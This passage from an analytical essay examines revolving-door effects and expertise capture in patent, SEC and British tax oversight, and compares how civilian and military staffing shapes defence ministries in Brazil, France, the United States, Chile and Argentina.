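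Tabakovic and Wollmann also considered whether an examiner might come to like a firm that sends good applications, grant it more patents for that reason, and later apply to work there. They found that examiners who later joined law firms, unlike those who stayed at the patent office, granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. The examiners had chosen their universities before deciding any applications, so the applications could not have caused the preference for the area.

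Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if the firms had only sent better applications, their patents should not have been cited less. This is the best evidence in this research that officials lowered a standard for firms they might join.

This pattern does not prove that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that tacit understandings or social norms would produce it too. They also do not conclude that the government should restrict where examiners work next, because the office might then struggle to recruit, and the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder. Their data cannot show whether the extra effort outweighs the bias. Patent examining is also an unusual form of oversight, because junior staff make many decisions with little supervision.

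The patent and SEC findings conflict less than they seem to. DeHaan and colleagues mostly measured how strict a lawyer was in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how an examiner treated one firm compared with others. An official can be skilled and strict in general but make an exception for a future employer. De Chiara and Schwarz summarise a study by Kempf that found a similar pattern among analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's. More accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs with the banks that underwrite securities, but so were analysts who had been too optimistic about particular deals.

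### What carries over to secondees

Nearly all these studies are about people who left a public body for good. The few results about people arriving from industry are mixed. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, Barbosa and Straub (2017) studied health procurement in Brazil and found that civil servants who later joined private suppliers had bought at lower prices, but officials who had come from a supplier were associated with larger purchases from it at higher prices.

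Newer research looks at less direct ties. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) noted in *Conflicted Regulators* that agencies commonly bar new officials from decisions about a former employer for a time, but that there was little evidence about these policies. Their study of indirect connections in the SEC's reviews of company filings has since appeared in *The Accounting Review*. Blumberg, in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, quotes Toynbee as saying that people from industry are well equipped to focus on high-risk areas but can be biased. The researchers write in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the old professional identities of officials from industry weaken over several years. A secondee on a two-year term may return to their employer before that happens.

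A secondee's prospects are also much more concentrated. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a sample of 495 people, of whom only 128 moved within the sector where they had previously worked, although such moves were more common in finance and defence. Someone who could work almost anywhere has little reason to please one firm, but a secondee usually expects to return to a particular one. Because that firm already employs the secondee, it doesn't need a public record of rewarding lenient officials to make the prospect of a job believable. It can still reward or punish the secondee's conduct through promotion, which outsiders would hardly notice but other employees considering a secondment would.

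This suggests that a secondee could have a stronger reason than a patent examiner to favour one firm. But the Commission's secondees, who also had jobs to return to, reported that expecting to go home had only a weak effect on them. A secondee may also have less freedom to grant favours if a senior official checks the work. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the patent estimate of 12.6% to 17.6% to secondees, even though they may face a similar temptation.

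The argument that job prospects make officials stricter also applies only partly to secondees. They have good reason to learn how the regulator works, because that knowledge is useful when they return to their employer. But since they already have a job, they have less need to impress prospective employers by winning hard cases. The SEC's Professional Accounting Fellows programme, which takes experienced accountants for a limited period, is closer to secondment. George Mason University's *Do Former Regulators Improve Quality Audits* (2024) cites it as an example of how regulators could exchange staff under firmer rules, but this is a policy suggestion, not evidence about how the fellows behave.

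None of these studies tests for expertise capture. An examiner who grants a weak patent to a future employer may know that it is weak, like the inspector who passes an unsafe valve in the hope of a job.

### The British tax secondments

In 2013 there was a dispute in Britain over staff who helped the government with new tax law and then returned to their employers. The Treasury and the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had borrowed them from the "big four" accountancy firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), which also advised clients on how to apply that law.

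In January 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned KPMG and other firms about tax avoidance. Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support* reports that the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, raised the case of a KPMG employee. She said he had been the "lead policy adviser" on secondment to the Treasury, where he advised on tax and innovation. He had worked there on the patent box, which taxes income from patents at a lower rate, and had since joined a KPMG team doing patent box work. Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax, replied that secondees provided technical support and did not set legislation, and that the firm was helping clients use the patent box as intended.

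The committee published its report on 26 April 2013. In UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013), Hodge compared the secondees to poachers who became gamekeepers for a time and then went back to poaching. She called the arrangement a "ridiculous conflict of interest" and wanted it banned in a code of conduct for tax advisers. The committee's formal recommendation, quoted in Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*, asked the Treasury only to make sure that the code set out how firms should manage such conflicts.

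The Treasury rejected the committee's analysis and called it absurd to suggest that government shouldn't work with business. Jim Harra, HMRC's director-general of business tax, said there were very few secondees and that senior officials directed them closely. In Tax Journal's *Secondments benefit the taxpayer, say tax bodies*, the Chartered Institute of Taxation argued that HMRC and the public gained significantly from secondments. The association for senior HMRC officials said it had seen no evidence of anything inappropriate. Its view deserves more weight than the firms' denials because its members worked for HMRC rather than the firms, although they had their own department to defend.

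The committee alleged two harms. The first was that secondees influenced the rules in favour of their firms and clients. Its evidence was mostly that they had the opportunity to do so. It argued that few MPs are tax experts and that Parliament relies on technical advice from people like the secondees. The firms conceded that their role might create a perception that they could influence the law to help larger clients at the expense of smaller businesses.

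In the reported exchange about the patent box, Hodge did not identify a provision that the KPMG secondee had changed for the worse. She called him the lead adviser, but Harra, quoted in The Independent's *Tax avoidance*, said that secondees were not in the lead on any of this work. Drafts of the patent box from before and after the secondee's arrival, with a record of who proposed each change, would be much better evidence than either statement. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the committee had grounds for suspicion but had not shown capture.

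The second alleged harm was that secondees took knowledge home and used it to help clients avoid tax. The committee had a clearer case for part of this claim, since KPMG agreed that the knowledge was useful. McCormick said secondees came back with a very good grasp of what Parliament intended and how the rules would work, which helped the firm advise clients. The Chartered Institute of Taxation replied that secondees gain no inside knowledge, because tax law and HMRC's guidance are open to everyone. But secondees may also learn which options officials rejected and which parts of a draft worried them, and published guidance may not include this.

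Misuse of the knowledge is harder to show. The committee said it had seen what looked like cases of former advisers helping clients to reduce their tax. But the patent box exists to reduce tax on patent income, so a client's lower tax bill isn't evidence of avoidance. The committee's case would have been more convincing with an example of a scheme that defeated Parliament's purpose and depended on something a secondee had learned at the Treasury.

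Inside knowledge does more obvious harm when a regulator needs to keep it secret. According to George Mason University, former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, joined KPMG and tipped it off about the board's inspection plans. A firm that knows which audits an inspector will examine can prepare them. A tax law is public once Parliament has passed it, so the advantage a tax secondee brings back to their employer is probably smaller and shorter-lived.

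HMRC said it guarded against misuse by watching the firms' advice carefully. That could work only if HMRC had enough experts of its own to recognise bad advice. In transfer pricing, which concerns the prices that companies in the same group charge one another, HMRC had 65 specialists and the four firms had 250, according to UK Parliament. Fiona Hotston Moore, an accountant at a smaller firm, told The Independent that part of the solution was to build up senior technical expertise inside HMRC. This would have helped with both alleged harms, because career staff with that expertise could question a secondee's draft and later recognise a scheme that abused it.

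The secondments continued, and in 2015 the Treasury defended them as a way to gain temporary expertise and give its own officials experience elsewhere. According to Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015), the big four lent the Treasury eight people between 2012 and 2014: three each from Deloitte and PwC, and one each from KPMG and EY (formerly Ernst & Young). In May 2015 Deloitte and PwC each had two people there, in sections that included the business and international tax group and the Office of Tax Simplification.

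*Taxation* thought these figures cast doubt on the committee's claim of undue influence. The small total makes it unlikely that secondees dominated the Treasury, but it is weak evidence about their influence over a particular rule. Hodge's main example involved one person and one tax relief. The Office of Tax Simplification had fewer than six full-time staff in 2013, so even one secondee would have been a large addition.

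### Secondees at other British regulators

Financial regulators have borrowed more people than the Treasury did. Insurance Age's *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority took 25 secondees from the big four in 2014 but lent them only five of its own staff.

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, had 23 industry secondees in the 2022–23 financial year, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament. Thirteen worked in legal services, nine in the chief economic adviser's office and only one in enforcement. A secondee's department is a poor guide to their influence, because the authority's lawyers and economists may also advise on its most sensitive decisions. The low number in enforcement therefore does not necessarily mean that the authority kept secondees away from those decisions.

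The Pensions Regulator also relied on people from major consultancies, which sell advice to the pension schemes it oversees. Its *Staff headcount and wage bill* counts 965 staff in December 2022, including secondees on the regulator's own payroll. That total can't show what share of the work the secondees did.

When Professional Pensions asked its readers about this reliance, a third were worried about conflicts of interest, but most thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The respondents were self-selected readers of an industry magazine, so they were hardly neutral. Several distinguished the regulator from HMRC, and one argued that the regulator did nothing that pension specialists would want to exploit for their clients. Others were more concerned, including one who complained that the regulator was ordering trustees to commission reviews from accountancy firms. That would give those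 firms a commercial interest in its decisions even without loopholes to find.

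## Defence ministries whose posts are held by officers

Some defence ministries borrow most of the people who run them from the armed services, whereas Britain's Treasury borrowed only a handful of people from accountancy firms. A defence ministry is an oversight body because it turns what elected politicians want into orders, plans and budgets for the armed services, and then checks what the services have done.

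Unlike a tax authority, a defence ministry directs the organisation it oversees, so it needs officers on its staff. A minister who wants to send troops abroad has to ask someone how many the mission would need. This becomes a problem when officers hold the posts that set policy as well as those that carry it out, and nobody else in the ministry could tell the minister that their answer is wrong.

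### Who holds the policy posts in Brazil

Alves Pimenta studied Brazil's defence ministry through archives and interviews between 2013 and 2022. Until 1999 the army, navy and air force each had their own ministry. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso then turned these into commands under a single Ministry of Defence. A general managed the transition and Cardoso's government took little interest in it, so the armed forces largely designed the body that was meant to oversee them.

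A decree of 2000 gave the new ministry a military side and a policy side. Only officers could work on the military side, which dealt with operations, intelligence and doctrine. Both officers and civilians could work on the policy side, which drafted defence policy and oversaw how the services carried it out.

The table gives Alves Pimenta's counts for selected years. Policy posts are the heads of the secretariats and departments responsible for policy and oversight.

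| Years | Policy posts: civilians | Policy posts: officers | All leadership posts: civilians | All leadership posts: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 4 | 8 | 6–8 | 30 |
| 2003 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 35 |
| 2009–10 | 7 | 9 | 13–16 | 38–41 |
| 2011–12 | 3 | 8 | 7–10 | 36 |
| 2015–16 | 4 | 11 | 23–24 | 55 |
| 2021–22 | 5 | 12 | 20–27 | 60–63 |

The total number of leadership posts doubled, and civilians took many of the new ones. The number of civilians in non-policy posts rose from 2–4 to 15–22, but their share of policy posts fell slightly, from 33% to 29%. Officers therefore kept control of policy, even though a count of civilians in all senior posts would have shown steady progress.

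Civilians came closest to holding an equal share of posts in Brazil's defence ministry in 2009–10, when Nelson Jobim was minister. Their number then fell from seven to three. A reorganisation under President Lula da Silva may explain much of the fall, because it had moved policy and strategy, intelligence, logistics and mobilisation to the joint staff on the military side.

In the early years, civilians ran the minister's private office, the legal office, internal control and the secretariat for internal organisation. Some of this work was important, such as the internal control secretariat's tracking of spending against the government's four-year plan. But officers ran the secretariats for policy and strategy and for logistics, so they wrote the goals that the civilians measured progress against.

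### How officers kept the posts

Brazilian law reserved some defence ministry posts for officers and none for civilians, so officers could lawfully continue to fill almost any vacancy. Because retired officers recruited through former colleagues also took posts meant for civilians, Alves Pimenta warns that anyone counting civilians must check which of them had military careers.

A former defence minister said that in 21 years the ministry had never held an open examination for civilian specialists. Most of its civilians were political appointees or on loan from elsewhere in government, and could lose their posts when the administration changed. Others had come from the armed forces general staff that preceded the ministry, and did administrative support.

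Civilians received little preparation for the work. One recalled a short afternoon class on how the ministry was organised, and another said they had no training at all. In 2011 the war college ran a three-month course for civilian staff. One participant, who already had a postgraduate degree, complained that it taught everyone the basics of defence at the same level, including people trained as executive secretaries. That participant later rose to a senior post and credited training for it, so better courses might have helped others too.

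Officers could also leave civilians out of the work. One civil servant said that colleagues had ostracised them and that their most important task one week was photocopying some papers. Another civilian became second in command of a defence-industry unit and found that officers elsewhere would not answer the phone. Officers were used to knowing the details of one another's careers but knew nothing about the newcomer, and some suspected the newcomer of corruption. The admiral in charge began making introductions, and after about two months people behaved normally. Some of the exclusion seems to have come from unfamiliarity rather than a plan to keep control.

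Officers changed posts about every two years, but they had a set routine for briefing their successors, which preserved their knowledge. Civilians could have given the ministry some continuity independent of the services, but they had no such routine, and a new civilian manager often arrived knowing very little.

This resembles the cycle in which borrowing staff leads to more borrowing, but it did not start with low pay. Brazil had hardly any civilian defence specialists in 1999, and Alves Pimenta accepts that officers may have met an immediate need that nobody else could. One civilian he interviewed saw no harm in officers being in command, because they knew how things worked. But the newcomer whose calls went unanswered had trouble finding officers who knew enough economics for the unit's work, and could name only one, a navy captain.

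Ministers were often too weak to change the staffing. Cardoso's first choice as minister, a career diplomat, never took office because the armed forces resisted him. José Viegas, another diplomat, tried to limit pay rises and reform military education, and resigned after the military openly defied him. Jobim lasted longer than any other minister, partly because he praised the services in public and negotiated changes with them.

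Alves Pimenta's own counts show that civilians held more policy posts under Jobim, an accommodating minister, than at any other time. This is hard to reconcile with Alves Pimenta's view that the survival of accommodating ministers was a sign that civilian control was failing. A minister who keeps the services' trust may be able to bring in civilians whom a more combative minister could not. This progress was easy to reverse after Jobim left. In 2018 a general became minister for the first time, and generals held the post throughout Jair Bolsonaro's presidency.

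### Few votes in defence

Politicians could have changed the law or held an examination much earlier. *Attention Deficits* (Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas, 2006) argues that Latin American politicians had sensible reasons not to bother. States in the region have rarely faced a serious threat from their neighbours, and by one count the paper cites, force has significantly changed borders in Central and South America only six times. Latin America spends less on defence than any other region. Its defence industries employ few people, so legislators who learn about defence cannot use it to win votes by bringing jobs to their districts, as US legislators can.

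For most of the region's history, presidents had more to fear from their own armies than from foreign ones. They could guard against a coup without learning enough about defence to judge whether the navy needed another ship. Professional military training widened the gap between politicians and officers. In the nineteenth century some leading politicians, such as the Argentine presidents Sarmiento and Roca, had moved between politics and the army. Foreign missions, mostly French and German, later trained officers as a separate profession with a tradition of suspicion towards civilian authority. Politicians increasingly left defence to these specialists.

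The former Brazilian minister gave Alves Pimenta a similar explanation, and added that a president can give defence ministry posts to generals without negotiating over them with Congress. The minister also said it is hard to persuade people that the ministry needs more civil servants when the armed forces already have 300,000 members.

This explains neglect of external defence better than neglect of security in general. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas cite a 2002 poll in which Latin Americans were more likely than people in the United States to call terrorism and public safety a very big problem. They still found little serious planning for these threats, and little defence reform even in Argentina, where civilian control was well established. Public concern evidently does not produce civilian expertise unless politicians think voters will reward them for building it.

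The argument also affects how well the term "capture" fits Brazil. Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the armed forces acted deliberately. The services did block ministers and press for posts, but they also filled posts that politicians had shown little wish to give to anyone else. "Expertise capture" may suit Brazil better because it doesn't require intent.

### Brazil's new civilian career

Brazil has since created a civilian career that includes defence. When Alves Pimenta did some of his interviews, the planning ministry was considering a proposal for a career of defence analyst. One official blamed the delay on the ministry's policy of avoiding careers confined to a single ministry. A law of June 2025 addressed this objection by creating a career of technical analyst in justice and defence, whose members can work in several ministries. Combining defence with public security may also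 have made the career easier to justify to voters.

The first open examination for the post followed (Meia Hora, *CNU convoca 712 candidatos para preencher ficha de investigação social*, 2026). In July 2026 the government appointed 250 people (Agência Brasil, *Governo nomeia 500 aprovados no CNU para carreiras transversais*, 2026). The career has 750 posts, and the government has authorised 62 more appointments if there are vacancies and funds (Diario de Pernambuco, *Ministério autoriza nomeação adicional de 124 aprovados no CPNU 2*, 2026).

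Itabira Online lists the Defence Ministry among the bodies the government intended the career for, but the ministry has to share the analysts with bodies working on justice and public security. Even a modest share could matter. One of Alves Pimenta's interviewees thought that 70 independent civilians, with no military career or family ties, could make a huge difference to the ministry.

The analysts belong to the Management Ministry, which sends them to work elsewhere, so officers do not control the analysts' careers. This makes the analysts more independent than retired colonels or political appointees. But they may move to another ministry just as they are becoming useful in defence. They also have a lot to learn. Agência Brasil reports that all of them must take a course of at least 360 hours from August to October 2026. They share it with recruits to a parallel career in economic and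 social policy, so much of it is probably about public administration in general.

With the examination, the ministry can find civilians from outside the armed forces, but that doesn't determine who gets the policy posts. Brazil's earlier experience shows that the number of civilians in a ministry can grow greatly without many of those posts going to them.

### What a minister gains from a second source

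Political scientists often describe civilian control as a relationship between a principal, the politician who delegates a job, and an agent, the armed service that does it. The service knows more about the work than the politician, so it can do less than it agreed to or exaggerate what the job costs. Alves Pimenta gives the example of services that overestimate the soldiers, ammunition and time they need for a deployment, then spend the extra money on their own projects.

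As Alves Pimenta describes it, Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilians in the ministry as extensions of the principal, the politician. They share the politician's interests and monitor the officers on the politician's behalf. Alves Pimenta instead treats career civilians as a second agent that the minister also has to watch. They have interests of their own, stay when ministers change and do some of the defence work themselves.

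The difference matters most when the politician is uninformed or uninterested. Civilians who merely act as an extension of such a politician will know little and ask few questions. Brazil's political appointees were like this, and Alves Pimenta concludes that the model Feaver developed for the United States fits Brazil better. A civilian with a secure career and her own knowledge of defence can tell a minister something he did not think to ask about.

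Adding civilians as a second agent alongside officers changes who controls information. Officers can decide how much the minister learns about a programme if only they can obtain and interpret the facts. They can no longer do this alone once civilians in the ministry can read and understand the same records, because the minister then gets two reports and can ask why they differ.

Alves Pimenta estimates how much each side gains under 16 combinations of what the officers do, what the civilians do and whom the minister punishes. If officers and civilians both do their jobs and the minister punishes nobody, each group scores 4 and the minister scores 6. If the civilians do their job but the officers cheat, the officers score 6 if they go unpunished and 2 if the minister punishes only them.

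These scores are estimates, but they allow a rough calculation of how likely punishment has to be. Suppose the civilians are honest, the minister never punishes the innocent, and *d* is the probability that the minister catches and punishes officers who cheat. The officers can expect 4 from honest work and

2*d* + 6(1 − *d*) = 6 − 4*d*

from cheating. Honesty pays better only if *d* is more than one half.

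Suppose a minister working alone would catch 20% of cheating. Cheating then brings the officers 5.2, so they will cheat. Now suppose independent civilians would catch half of all cheating, including half of what the minister would miss. The minister and the civilians together catch 60%, cheating brings only 3.6, and the officers do better by being honest. But if the civilians are retired colonels who share the officers' assumptions, they may catch very little that the minister would have missed, and the officers would then still do better by cheating. The example assumes that the minister acts on what the civilians report, since their skill makes no difference to *d* if he ignores them.

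The model can also fail if the two groups get on too well. If they cheat together and nobody punishes them, each group scores 6, whereas civilians who expose the officers score only 5. Too much rivalry is also dangerous, because checking on each other may become so burdensome that both groups stop doing it. Alves Pimenta therefore wants the groups to cooperate on the work while remaining willing to report each other's failures, a balance that is hard for a minister to maintain.

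Civilians in Brazil's ministry lacked the security, knowledge and access to be a second agent, so the ministry never reached the point of having to find this balance. Officers ran both the activities and many of the units that oversaw them, so in effect they monitored themselves. The services also bypassed the ministry. An official who took part in budget talks recalled that commanders came in person with their planning teams, bringing the number of people in the room to about 12 instead of four. Congress, too, got most of its information about defence from the services.

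### Civilians in the French and American ministries

Alves Pimenta uses France as an example of the model working. Civilians made up only 24% of the French armed forces ministry's workforce in 2021, because that total includes the army, navy and air force, but they were concentrated in the parts that manage the ministry and buy its equipment. In the table, senior civilians are those in category A, the grade responsible for designing policy and supervising others. Each figure is a percentage of the workforce in that part of the ministry.

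| Part of the ministry | All civilians | Senior civilians | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretariat | 75 | 19 | 8 |
| Armaments directorate | 80 | 45 | 16 |
| Joint staff | 25 | 5 | 36 |
| Army | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Whole ministry | 24 | 6 | 13 |

France's defence ministry has plenty of military expertise but does not rely on it for everything. Senior civilians outnumber officers by more than two to one in the general secretariat, which turns the minister's decisions into guidelines and policy, and by nearly three to one in the armaments directorate. The joint staff has about seven officers for every senior civilian.

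The French ministry also recruits and trains differently from Brazil's. Most civilians come through competitive selection, and many have postgraduate degrees in related subjects. The ministry offers further training through specialist state schools. Some civilians work on contracts of up to three years or transfers of up to four, but civilians generally stay longer than officers, who have fixed postings and retire earlier. Retired officers do not appear among the civilian staff.

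The civilians work in the army, navy and air force, but those services' budgets do not pay for them, which limits commanders' influence and helps protect the civilians' independence. Interviewees described officers as reliable colleagues, though newly arrived officers sometimes wanted another officer to confirm a civilian's advice. Senior managers often had to step in, and the civilian's view usually prevailed.

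France still uses more officers where their experience is most valuable. In the ministry's international relations directorate, interviewees reported more officers in the sections covering Africa and Asia, where French forces had active missions, than in the section covering Latin America, where they had none. An officer who has recently served in a region may know things about it that no career civilian does. This is a good reason to borrow staff, and France could do so without giving officers control of the whole ministry.

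The United States, Alves Pimenta's third case, gives its civilian staff less training and tends to hire experienced people, many of them from universities, research organisations and private industry. They can give the secretary of defence a view from outside the armed forces, but someone from a weapons manufacturer may be less willing to question the price of that company's weapons.

Officers can also gain influence by staffing a single office, as they did in the United States. General George Marshall, who became secretary of defence in 1950, routed communication with his subordinates through a new executive office. Officers filled much of it, and according to Alves Pimenta, the services used it to regain influence over policy and get round the secretary's civilian staff. But Marshall also increased civilian control over the defence budget by letting officials from the government's budget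 bureau help prepare it.

### How far the evidence goes

Alves Pimenta's Brazilian evidence includes 15 anonymous interviews, mostly with civil servants and senior government officials. The account of officers excluding civilians therefore comes largely from the civilians. He could not reach any civilian who had worked in the ministry under Bolsonaro, when generals ran it. His French interviewees were civil servants describing their own workplace, and they had some reason to present themselves as influential. The staffing figures are the firmest part of his case because they do not depend on anyone's recollection.

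Three countries are too few to separate the effect of staffing from everything else that differs between them. France fought major wars and survived an attempted coup by its generals over Algeria, so its politicians paid close attention to defence. They might have kept control of the services even with fewer civilians in the ministry. Alves Pimenta recognises that political attention affects the outcome, but his comparison cannot show how much difference civilian staff would make to a minister who didn't care about defence.

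The French and American cases also provide little evidence for the most distinctive part of the model, which is that a minister learns more because officers and civilians compete to inform him. Alves Pimenta found that the two groups mostly cooperated and had similar interests in both countries, and he leaves rivalry between them to future research. The French case shows that a ministry can have capable civilians who work well with officers, but not that those civilians often tell the minister when the officers are wrong.

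Civilian officials who are independent of the services but know little about defence may not improve oversight either. Alves Pimenta cites Mukherjee's work on India, where civilian officials have considerable power over defence but are poorly informed about it, which causes friction with the services and reduces their efficiency. Replacing the officers in Brazil's ministry with equally uninformed civilians would have made it more independent but no better at judging what the services told it.

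Finally, the dissertation does not measure results. Alves Pimenta rates each country's politicians, officers and civilians as strong or weak, and describes the French system as efficient, but these are his own judgements. His Brazilian chapter also doesn't follow a false claim through the ministry to see whether anyone noticed it. The closest it comes is when the official who took part in the budget talks recalls seeing purchase requests for the navy's submarine programme that civilians could not understand. This suggests that the civilians could not have spotted an inflated request, but the requests may have been reasonable.

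## Scrutiny of defence strategy and budgets

The list of threats a country plans for determines which ships, soldiers and training its armed services can ask for. Civilians who let officers decide on those threats and how to respond to them have therefore accepted much of the spending before they see the requests. In Brazil, someone had made these decisions before the navy sent the ministry its requests to buy submarines.

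### Who names the threats

Kenkel and Jenne (2025), in *Binding militaries to democratic concepts*, examine what happens when officers decide this largely among themselves. They compare Brazil with Chile, which returned to democracy at about the same time. Their argument has four steps:

1. Civilians take part in writing defence policy and have real control over it.
2. They can therefore decide which threats the policy treats as most important.
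3. Those threats shape what officers believe the armed forces are for.
4. The forces become better at the jobs that elected governments give them, which is what Kenkel and Jenne mean by effectiveness.

If civilians are absent from the first step, identifying threats, officers tend to pick ones that call for a military response and keep preparing for them after the world has changed. Kenkel and Jenne think civilian involvement is necessary for an effective military, but they do not claim it is enough.

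Kenkel and Jenne don't expect civilians to correct officers on tactics. They distinguish specialised military knowledge from a wider understanding of security, which covers the safety of individual people as well as states and includes dangers that an army cannot fight. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas had explained why Latin American politicians never bothered to learn about defence. Kenkel and Jenne accept that explanation for technical and operational matters, but point out that civil society did much to develop the wider view of security from the 1980s onwards. The armed forces are therefore not the only possible source of expertise on strategy. A civilian who can't judge a submarine may still be able to say whether the country has an enemy that submarines would deter.

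To test the argument, Kenkel and Jenne looked at who drafted each country's defence documents and what the documents treated as threats. In 1995 the group that wrote Brazil's first National Defence Policy had 28 members, three of them civilians. The armed forces now write the policy among themselves and consult civilian parts of the government in the final round. The commandant of the army's staff college led the drafting of the first National Defence Strategy.

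Alves Pimenta views the documents from Nelson Jobim's time as minister more favourably, and credits both the strategy and a white paper with bringing officers and civil society together. According to Kenkel and Jenne, only the white paper of 2011 involved many outsiders. A think tank helped to organise workshops around the country, and a committee on which civilians were a minority then decided what to keep. Outsiders had the most say in the white paper, but it was not binding and influenced what the forces did much less than the other two documents.

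Brazil has almost no serious military threats from abroad, and its policy documents reflect this. Yet successive versions of those documents became more permissive about using the forces inside the country, and military exercises still concentrate on domestic enemies. As late as 2021, special forces were training against invented groups that closely resembled left-wing movements, some current and others extinct since the 1970s. The army called the resemblance a coincidence. Someone with no military training could have questioned this choice of opponents, especially the groups resembling movements that no longer existed.

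Foreign ministry officials were the only group of civilians with real access. Brazil's documents give diplomacy and international institutions a large part in the country's security, and Kenkel and Jenne attribute this to the ministry's role in the drafting.

In Chile, civilians gained influence over the defence white papers after General Pinochet left politics in 1998. Officers still contributed a great deal, but civilians in the ministry increasingly set the guiding directives, and academics attended the preparatory seminars. From 2002 the papers used the term "human security", meaning the security of people as well as the state. In 2010 a new definition of "threat" required a concrete cause for concern, so a country no longer counted as a threat merely for being a neighbour. International cooperation became one of the forces' five main areas of work.

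Chile's defence ministry kept many serving and retired officers and had too few civilian experts to recruit from. Some of the civilian direction came from the foreign ministry, whose directives the defence ministry had to carry out. A defence ministry that relies heavily on military staff may therefore still revise its strategy if another part of government has clear goals.

Reform also suited some of Chile's officers. Juan Emilio Cheyre, who commanded the army from 2002 to 2006, had seen the Spanish public applaud its soldiers for peacekeeping and wanted the same for Chile. Kenkel and Jenne argue that the officers' consent would not have been enough without civilian control over policy, but two countries are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

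The fourth step has the least support, because Kenkel and Jenne do not measure how well either military performs. They use strategic planning as a proxy for effectiveness, and they judge planning partly by whether civilian leaders and civil society take part in it. A country that involves civilians will therefore look more effective partly by definition, regardless of how well its army would fight.

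They add some observations about actual capability, but funding could explain them. Chile's forces have a good reputation and modern equipment, but they also received 10% of the state copper company's export revenue for decades, until a new funding system replaced this in 2019. Brazil spends between 75% and 90% of its military budget on salaries, bonuses and pensions, which leaves little for equipment regardless of who writes the strategy.

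### Argentina's civilian ministry

Argentina went much further than Chile in putting civilians in charge. Battaglino and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Evolution of the Argentina Ministry of Defense since 1983*, report that in 2021 every secretary, undersecretary and director in the ministry was a civilian. Between 1990 and 2005, however, Argentina produced only one directive on defence policy, and the joint chiefs of staff wrote it without civilians.

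Three decrees changed this in 2006 and 2007. The first limited the forces' principal mission to resisting armed attack by other states and gave the ministry the power to approve military planning. The second let civilian officials decide what equipment the forces needed, and the third set the order in which everyone had to plan. A civilian directorate now drafts the defence policy directive, which the president approves. The joint staff then proposes a directive for military planning, which the minister approves. Officers work out the detailed plans and the capabilities those plans require, and discuss the draft weekly with the civilian director of planning.

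Rules like these let civilians refuse a request without matching the expertise of the officers who made it. If the army wants to send an officer on a foreign counterinsurgency course, the ministry will say no, because the law confines the forces to external defence. The official who refuses needs only to know the law. But someone who knows only the rule cannot tell when it has become a bad one. An army general complained to the researchers that civilians did not understand why officers should study new forms of conflict, as officers in neighbouring countries do.

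Argentina's governments appointed more of the civilian defence experts the country already had, drawing them into the ministry from universities, political parties and the staff of congressional committees. Many had taken up the subject in the 1980s, after a dictatorship that killed thousands of its own citizens and lost a war. The Justicialist Party alone has a defence commission with around 60 expert members. Battaglino and Pion-Berlin rank Argentina's community of defence experts alongside Brazil's as the largest in South America, and Kenkel and Jenne note that Brazil has two sizeable academic associations working on defence and security. A shortage of specialists may have justified filling Brazil's ministry with officers in 1999, but it is a poor excuse now.

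They did not give those experts a permanent career. Each minister chooses new people, and advisers on strategic planning change with each government. The ministry had some continuity in 2021, partly by luck, because Agustín Rossi, minister from 2013 to 2015, had returned to the post and brought his old team back. In the 1990s, President Carlos Menem had let officers back into the ministry and cut its main civilian-run units from 19 to 11.

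In late 2025, according to press reports, President Javier Milei made the army's chief, Carlos Presti, defence minister. The person who approves the military's plans therefore came from the military, although the appointment did not itself repeal the decrees or remove the civilian directors. Without career staff, a minister can also freely choose who else reads those plans.

Battaglino has a stake in the ministry's reputation. He was rector of the National Defence University, a post the ministry fills, and he interviewed the eight senior officials whose accounts support much of the article. Even so, the article reports that the forces spend 90% of their budget on salaries and pensions, have not modernised properly and are poorly prepared to defend the country.

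Argentina therefore had the civilian planning that Kenkel and Jenne recommend, yet its forces could not do their main job properly. This fits their claim that civilian involvement is necessary but not sufficient. However, it weakens one part of their case against Brazil, because Argentina, with civilians in charge, spent at least as large a share of its defence budget on personnel as Brazil did.

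### The American dispute over "muted" civilians

The United States has thousands of civilian defence officials and laws that give them authority over officers. Yet a commission that Congress appointed to review the national defence strategy warned in its report, *Providing for the Common Defense* (Edelman and Roughead, 2018), that civilian voices had become "relatively muted" on central policy questions. The commission was most concerned about how the Pentagon divided forces between regions. Moving ships from the Middle East to the Pacific is partly a logistical matter, but it also affects which allies feel safe and which enemies see an opportunity. The commission said civilians should make such choices, with military advice.

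The commission said the defence secretary and his civilian advisers already had enough legal authority but were not using it effectively, and it did not ask for new powers. Kwak made a similar complaint about the SEC and the investment banks' models. But the commission's evidence was mostly an impression its members formed during their review. The chapter on civil-military relations does not identify a decision that officers took in the civilians' place.

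In *Is civilian control of the military eroding?*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, O'Hanlon (2018) called the warning "seriously overstated". He accepted that the defence secretary, James Mattis, had taken too long to appoint civilian colleagues. But he reviewed policy on Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, Afghanistan and Syria and found either that civilian and military leaders in the Pentagon agreed or that the White House had made the main decision.

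Civilians' agreement with officers about a military plan is weak evidence that they scrutinised it effectively. They may have examined the plan and found it sound, or they may have been unable to find anything wrong with it. Mattis was a retired general, so his agreement with serving generals is even harder to interpret. O'Hanlon shared this concern and suggested that the defence community had too much consensus on some questions, such as expanding NATO.

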